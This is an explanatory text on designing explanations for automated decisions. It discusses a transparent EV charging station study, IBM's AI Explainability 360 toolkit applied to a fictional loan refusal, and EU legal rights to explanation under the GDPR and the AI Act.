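To find out whether a needs-based explanation improves decisions, a team would have to test it both on cases where the system is right and on cases where it is wrong. The hospital team, for example, could have asked clinicians to assess past patients with known outcomes, with and without the list of risk factors. If the team had included only patients for whom the model was right, an explanation that made clinicians accept every prediction would have appeared to improve their decisions.

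### Drivers who just wanted to charge their cars

Amsterdam has charging stations that adjust how fast electric cars charge according to grid demand and the supply of solar power. The city, a design agency and two research institutes wanted to make these decisions visible to drivers. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues joined the project, helped with the design and led the evaluation, which they describe in *Tensions in transparent urban AI* (2022).

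The designers first interviewed five drivers about their needs, then built a full-size cardboard charging station with a tablet on top. The screen showed which rules affected the charging speed, such as priority for shared cars, and how each was changing it at that moment. At the end, a "receipt" showed how much electricity the driver had received and which rules had changed in the meantime. The station did not actually work, so a researcher changed the screens with a hidden remote control.

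Nine drivers tried it at a motorist charging site in the centre of the Netherlands, five with the first version and four with a slightly improved one. They went through the steps of charging their car while thinking aloud and were then interviewed. The researchers worked out the experts' view from project documents.

| | Experts in the project | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| The automated decisions | Hidden, and therefore a threat to public acceptance | Mostly acceptable, or of no interest |
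| The explanations | Truthful information that lets drivers judge whether the rules are fair | Too much to read while plugging in a car |
| What the information is for | Understanding and accepting the system | Choosing a setting, a cheaper price or a better time to charge |

Several drivers mistook the list of rules for a menu of options and tried to work out what to choose. After learning that they could change nothing, one of them asked, "If I have no influence on it, what should I do with it?" Another wanted to know how full the battery was and how long it would take to charge fully. Drivers who disagreed with a decision mostly said they would look for another charging point, and hardly anyone thought of complaining to the system's operators.

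The participants showed little interest in most of the rules, but they noticed the one that gave priority to shared cars. None of the nine drove a shared car, so this rule could put them at a disadvantage. Many objected to it or asked who decided what counted as a shared car. One Amsterdam resident worried that local politicians would take the policy further.

An earlier paper on the project, *Designing a Smart Electric Vehicle Charge Point of Algorithmic Transparency*, concludes that transparency benefits professionals more than the citizens it is supposed to serve. The study involved only nine people and one prototype, which is too little evidence to generalize from. The drivers also had little to lose, since they regarded any electricity they got while parked in the city as a bonus. People with more at stake, such as a customer whose bank has blocked a transfer, would probably care more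 about an explanation.

Some of the burden came from the presentation. The first version gave the charging speed in amperes, which meant little to people. One driver said she would be interested in how the system worked, but only afterwards. Defenders of explanation can also argue that drivers could object to the rule about shared cars only because the screen had told them about it, and that a public debate about the rule might be worth some irritation. Alfrink and colleagues take a similar view and recommend giving citizens a way to discuss the rules with the people who set them. This recommendation is also relevant to the earlier objection that participants have too little power.

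Even so, designers' research should allow for the finding that a particular user needs no explanation at a particular moment. Many methods make this finding unlikely. The paediatricians' ratings, for example, ruled nothing out. A team can allow for it by including a version without explanations in its sessions and asking people what they would do differently with the information. It can also let them remove items one by one, as Wiegand and colleagues did with the picture in the self-driving car.

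The team should record who doesn't need an explanation and when. A driver plugging in a car may need only the expected charging time, but may later want the reasons for slow charging listed on the receipt. A resident who objects to the policy needs the full rules, perhaps on the city's website.

This also makes legal duties easier to handle. Eiband distinguishes a pragmatic view, in which explanations should help people use a system, from a normative one, in which law or ethics requires information to be available whether or not most users look at it. The drivers' indifference is a good pragmatic reason to take most of the rules off the charging screen, but on the normative view the city would still have to publish them for people like the resident who worried about shared cars.

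## Guidance for data scientists compared on a credit decision

A team can also start with what explanation algorithms can produce and choose from that. Several companies offer free toolkits for this, mainly to data scientists. IBM released AI Explainability 360 in 2019 with eight explanation algorithms. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes the toolkit and provides a decision tree for choosing an algorithm.

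### The toolkit's decision tree

Each fork in the tree is a question about the kind of explanation someone wants. The right-hand column below applies the questions to a bank that uses a model to assess loans.

| Question | Options | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person ask for more? | Static or interactive | A letter with reasons, or a dialogue about them |
| What needs explaining? | Data or model | The past loans used for training, or the way the model treats applicants |
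| How much of the model? | Local or global | One refusal, or the model's behaviour in general |
| If local, where does the explanation come from? | Self-explaining or post-hoc | A reason the model produces with its decision, or one that another algorithm works out afterwards |
| If global, can people read the model itself? | Directly interpretable or post-hoc | A short set of rules that makes the decisions, or an explanation added to a complex model |
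| If post-hoc, what form? | Local: samples or features. Global: surrogate or visualisation | Similar applicants or the applicant's own details. A simpler model that imitates the original, or a chart |

Most branches end at an algorithm in the toolkit. In 2019, three ended in a question mark because IBM had no algorithm for them: interactive explanations, the distribution of the data, and visualisations of a whole model.

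Arya and colleagues follow three people through the tree, who all want a static explanation of a bank's existing model. A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve Alice's application. The officer takes the local, post-hoc and samples branches and reaches ProtoDash, which finds similar applicants whom the bank also approved. Bob, whose application failed, wants to know what he could change. He follows the officer's route until the last fork, where he chooses features instead of samples and reaches the Contrastive Explanation Method, the algorithm the hospital team used for its list of risk factors. A bank executive wants to know whether the model generally relies on sensible factors, and takes the global, post-hoc and surrogate branches to an algorithm that uses the complex model to train a simpler one.

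The loan officer has another option if her predecessors wrote down the reasons for their decisions. An algorithm called TED can learn from these records to predict a reason along with each decision, in words that loan officers use. Few organisations keep such records, so IBM demonstrated TED on 10,000 invented employees, using 25 made-up rules about why people leave a company. Another drawback is that TED predicts the reason an officer would have written, which may not be what determined the model's decision.

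The toolkit also includes a web demonstration and a tutorial on credit approval, both using data from the credit-scoring company FICO. Both feature a data scientist, a loan officer and a bank customer, and the tutorial uses a different method for each. The data scientist wants to understand the model as a whole and gets a directly interpretable model made of weighted rules, while the customer gets the reasons for one decision.

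Microsoft's InterpretML and a set of resources from H2O.ai partly overlap with the IBM toolkit. According to a comparison by Arya and colleagues, both offered directly interpretable models and post-hoc explanations in 2019, but neither could explain a dataset or measure the quality of an explanation. The IBM toolkit had grown to ten methods by the time of a follow-up paper, *AI Explainability 360* (2021).

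### Does the toolkit leave out end users?

Liao, Gruen and Miller complained in 2020 that guides sorted by stages of model development do not directly address what end users need. Liao was also one of the researchers behind the IBM toolkit.

The criticism fits the toolkit's software well, because Arya and colleagues arranged the code by stages of model development, expecting data scientists and developers to be its main users. It fits the tree less well. The forks between data and model and between self-explaining and post-hoc concern the developer's work, but the three people at the bank differ at two other forks. The choice between local and global separates the executive from the other two. Liao, Gruen and Miller also kept this choice in their classification because it matters not only to data scientists. The loan officer and Bob differ at the choice between samples and features, which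 depends on what each wants to do.

The tutorial and the tree therefore distinguish audiences but assume what each audience needs. Bob wants to know what to change because Arya and colleagues wrote him that way, and they do not report asking any refused applicants. They say that a data scientist would normally use the tree on other people's behalf, "with the consumer's needs in mind", but the tree has no step for finding out what those needs are. If a real applicant in Bob's position mainly wanted to know whether a person had looked at his application, the data scientist would still arrive at the Contrastive Explanation Method.

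### One refusal, four methods

Suppose a bank's neural network estimates how likely each applicant is to fall behind on a loan, and the bank automatically refuses anyone above 20 per cent. Ivana Kolar, a baker, applies online for 6,000 euros to replace her van. The model's estimate for her is 31 per cent, partly because her record shows a missed payment five months ago. In fact, another Ivana Kolar missed the payment, and a credit agency has mixed up their records.

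A data scientist with the toolkit would probably take Bob's route. The Contrastive Explanation Method might find that the bank would have accepted Ivana if 45 per cent of her credit card limit had been free instead of 10 per cent, and if her last missed payment had been 14 months ago instead of five. The toolkit then gives each change an importance between 0 and 1:

importance = 1 − e^(−d/σ)

Here d is the size of the change and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much applicants differ on that detail. If σ is 30 percentage points for the card limit and 20 months for missed payments, the card limit gets 1 − e^(−35/30), or about 0.69, and the missed payment gets 1 − e^(−9/20), or about 0.36. A higher number means Ivana is further from a value the bank would accept, but she could easily read it as how heavily each detail counted against her.

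Even so, the explanation helps her see that the bank has made a mistake, because she has never missed a payment. But she doesn't know where the bank got this record or how to correct it, and no branch of the tree leads to that information.

A designer writing a scenario would start with Ivana's day. Ivana reads the refusal on her phone between customers, and the seller will hold the van only until Friday. She has to decide whether to try another lender, wait or dispute the decision, so she needs to know how quickly the bank can review her case and whether a second application would count against her. The designer can identify these needs in an afternoon, but will probably not think of the second Ivana Kolar unless they have heard of such mix-ups.

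The first stage of Eiband's process could uncover the mix-up, because it brings in the bank's staff. Someone in a workshop may mention that the agency matches records by name and date of birth, and sometimes matches them wrongly. Applicants could then read about the agency on a card and choose to have it explained, even if they had perhaps assumed that income decides everything. The result would describe the system in general, but wouldn't give the reasons for Ivana's 31 per cent. The method also suits a bank less well than a fitness app, because most people apply for loans too rarely to form much of a mental model from experience.

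With the question-driven process, the team would interview people the bank had recently refused. These applicants might ask which details counted against them, what they could change, where the bank got its information and whether a person had checked the decision. The team could use the mapping guide to match the first two questions to algorithms, and answer the others from the bank's own procedures. The team would probably not learn about record matching this way, because applicants don't know enough to ask about it.

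| | Toolkit's tree | Scenario | Mental-model stages | Question elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A model and the available algorithms | A person with something to do | What staff know and users believe | What users ask |
| Who decides what to explain | The data scientist | The designer | Users, from options that the team prepares | The team, guided by users' questions |
| Output | An algorithm and its explanation | A list of possible needs | A target mental model | Questions in order of priority, matched to answers |
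| Cost | Low once a model exists, plus the work of checking the result | Low, plus conversations to check the story | High: staff workshops and several rounds with users | Moderate: interviews, then time with engineers |
| What it could miss for Ivana | Where the record came from and how to correct it | The mix-up, and what the model can reveal | The reasons for her own score | The mix-up, which she can't ask about |

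A bank with little time could combine a scenario, half a dozen interviews and one long conversation with the people who manage its data. This would take less work than the full mental-model process and would probably uncover most of the same needs, but nobody has tested the combination.

### What interviews cannot tell the team

If the interviews show that refused applicants want their main reasons in order of importance, the team still has to find out whether an algorithm can rank those reasons correctly. Applicants cannot help with that. Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, warn that post-hoc methods often only approximate the model they explain, and that someone can deliberately manipulate them.

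The IBM toolkit has a measure of faithfulness that can detect some errors. A data scientist replaces one of the applicant's details with a neutral value, notes the model's new estimate, restores the detail and moves on to the next one. If the explanation is faithful, replacing the details that it calls most important should lower the estimate most. For Ivana, the results might look like this:

| Detail replaced | Importance in the explanation | New estimate (originally 31%) |
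|---|---|---|
| Free share of card limit | 0.5 | 15% |
| Last missed payment | 0.3 | 21% |
| Accounts opened this year | 0.2 | 27% |

The score is the correlation between the last two columns with its sign reversed, so it ranges from 1 (best) to −1 (worst). This explanation scores 0.98. If the algorithm had swapped the first and last importance values, the explanation would have scored −0.98, but Ivana could not have told which version was right. Since empty explanations can satisfy people as much as real ones, a user test that measured only satisfaction might not reveal the error either.

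The measure depends on neutral values that the data scientist has to choose. For a black-and-white image, a blank pixel is a reasonable choice, but it is hard to say what a neutral number of months since a missed payment would be. Arya and colleagues describe the measure as a stand-in for testing with people, which they call the gold standard. Testing with people can show whether they understand and can use an explanation, but only a test on the model can show whether the explanation is true.

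Counterfactual explanations are easier to check. The bank can enter 45 per cent and 14 months, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the model accepts Ivana. If it does, the statement is true of that version of the model. The bank would also have to say how long the statement will remain true, because Ivana may spend nine months paying off her card and then reapply after the bank has retrained the model and its requirements have changed.

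The most reliable solution is to make decisions with a model that people can read. One algorithm in the toolkit learns short rules, such as "refuse if less than 20 per cent of the card limit is free and there is a missed payment in the past year". These rules are the exact reason for a refusal if the bank decides by them, but if it only trains them to imitate its neural network, they may give a different result from the network for Ivana. Bell and colleagues cite growing evidence that readable models lose little or no accuracy, and the bank could check this on its own past loans.

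This is a good reason to talk to applicants before training the model. A bank that knows it will have to give exact reasons can choose a readable model at the start, which the hospital team could no longer do. Data scientists should also join the research early, since they can warn a designer not to promise applicants a ranking that nobody can calculate reliably.

### What the law entitles a refused customer to know

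The bank's choice of what to explain is also a legal matter. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

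Dun & Bradstreet told the woman that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her. Its information even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city authorities who had to enforce that decision disagreed. A second court then asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. His list included the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the scores of other people from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's explanation was correct.

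The CJEU, by contrast, held in February 2025 that the woman had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, including which data the company had used. The explanation is meant to let people state their view of a decision and contest it. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court added that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

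If a company considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it has to show that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The same applies to other people's personal data, so the bank should be careful about showing Ivana the similar applicants that ProtoDash finds, even though a loan officer may already have access to their files.

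By this reasoning, the two changes found by the Contrastive Explanation Method would be a good start for Ivana. The words "actually applied" also give the bank a legal reason to test its explanations for faithfulness. The CJEU did not discuss particular explanation algorithms, but a bank could hardly defend a list of reasons that put the least important one first. The toolkit's tree omits Ivana's need to check whether the missed payment was hers, but she could do this through her right of access to her personal data, which the Court distinguished from the right to an explanation.

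Dun & Bradstreet, the credit agency, had to explain itself even though it was the phone company that had refused the contract. Mondaq's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes the earlier ruling behind this. In 2023, the CJEU decided that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give somebody a contract. A design team at a company that relies on such a score might not have access to the model whose output its customers want explained.

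### A second right, with a disputed start

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can require the organisation, which in Ivana's case is the bank, to give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists credit scoring among the high-risk uses.

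*EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, points out that the right also covers decisions in which a person took part. If a loan officer had considered Ivana's score and then refused her, the bank might argue that the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions did not apply. Under Article 86, it would still have to explain what the score had contributed. This meets a different need from explaining the reasons for the score, because a full answer also has to cover what the officer did with it.

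As the law is worded, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027, but it did not postpone Article 86. The amended timetable, available as Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the date for everything it does not list separately.

However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that its system will not legally be high-risk until December 2027, so nobody can use Article 86 against it before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. The applicant's reading fits the text slightly better, and a bank that prepares for it now will also be ready if the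 later date is correct.

### Legal minimums and useful explanations

Eiband and colleagues anticipated some of this in 2018, when they described how legal and ethical (normative) reasons for explaining would lead to a different design than practical (pragmatic) ones. The last column shows the CJEU's later ruling alongside their comparison.

| | Normative view | Pragmatic view | CJEU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
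| Purpose | Full understanding, and trust that comes from being able to look | Effective use | Being able to contest a decision |
| Level of detail | Comprehensive | An overview | Concise and intelligible |
| Subject | The algorithm in general | The particular output in front of the user | The general procedure and the individual result |
| Where it appears | A separate page, such as a help page | Within the main screens | Somewhere easily accessible |

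Eiband and colleagues thought that, on the normative view, just having the option of getting an explanation might be enough, even if the explanation was not user-friendly. The CJEU expects more. Its reasons are normative, but the explanation it describes has to be short, understandable and about the person's own case, which in some ways puts it closer to the pragmatic column. A company that published 40 pages about its algorithm on a help page would not satisfy the Court or help Ivana by Friday.

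The two kinds of reason can still conflict. Eiband places her five-stage process on the pragmatic side, and users who choose what they want explained may leave out something the law requires. If applicants showed no interest in whether the bank used their home address, the team could keep it off the main screen, but the bank would still have to tell Ivana if she asked. Eiband and colleagues recommend combining the two views, treating the legal right as a minimum and adding good design to it. A team could mark the legally required items before showing users any options, and ask users only where and how those items should appear.

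Explanations can also meet legal requirements without being much use. Bell and colleagues describe the United States' Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give a specific reason for refusing a loan. Lenders choose from a standard list of reasons, such as "Too many recently opened accounts with balances". This tells an applicant which part of her record to check, but to plan a new application she would also need to know how many accounts would have been acceptable and how long to wait.

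### A playbook that starts with stakeholders

Bell and colleagues try to combine law and design in a playbook for people who build automated decision systems. They write for these technologists because most regulations require systems to be transparent without specifying how. A team works through the playbook's four steps in order.

1. List the stakeholders, such as developers, policymakers, staff who use the system and people affected by its decisions.
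2. Choose each stakeholder's goals from six categories: validity, trust, fairness, privacy, learning and support, and recourse, which means being able to do something about a decision.
3. Define the purpose of each explanation as a question, using the XAI Question Bank.
4. Choose a method that can answer the question.

For Ivana, the goal would be recourse, the question would be what has to change for the bank to accept her, and the method would be a counterfactual explanation. The toolkit's tree also led to this method, but the playbook gives the team a reason for choosing it. The playbook also prompts the team to sort its legal duties by whether they concern data, an algorithm or an outcome, and by whether they apply to one person or the whole system. This could help the bank see that Ivana's right to see her data is separate from her right to an explanation.

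Bell and colleagues go too far when they claim that technologists who start from stakeholders' needs will comply with laws such as the right to explanation. A team could satisfy every applicant it interviewed and still fail to disclose some of the data it used. Bell and colleagues wrote before the EU adopted the AI Act and before the CJEU clarified the GDPR, so a team using the playbook today should add a step to check current legal requirements.

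Bell and colleagues use the example of a system at Portugal's national employment agency, which rates unemployed people as having a low, medium or high risk of being out of work for a year or more. Job counsellors use the rating to decide who gets help such as retraining. The agency gave counsellors a SHAP explanation showing the main factors that raised or lowered each person's risk, and gave its policy officials a bias audit. According to research that Bell and colleagues cite, the explanations made counsellors more confident in their decisions but made those decisions somewhat worse.

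The developers had considered the needs of counsellors, policymakers and other practitioners, but not those of the unemployed people. Someone rated low-risk might believe she was in serious danger of staying out of work, and want to appeal to get better help. A technologist following the playbook would have listed her as a stakeholder, but would not necessarily have talked to her. Bell and colleagues recommend participatory design only as a further measure, so the technologist could complete all four steps by guessing what she wanted to know.
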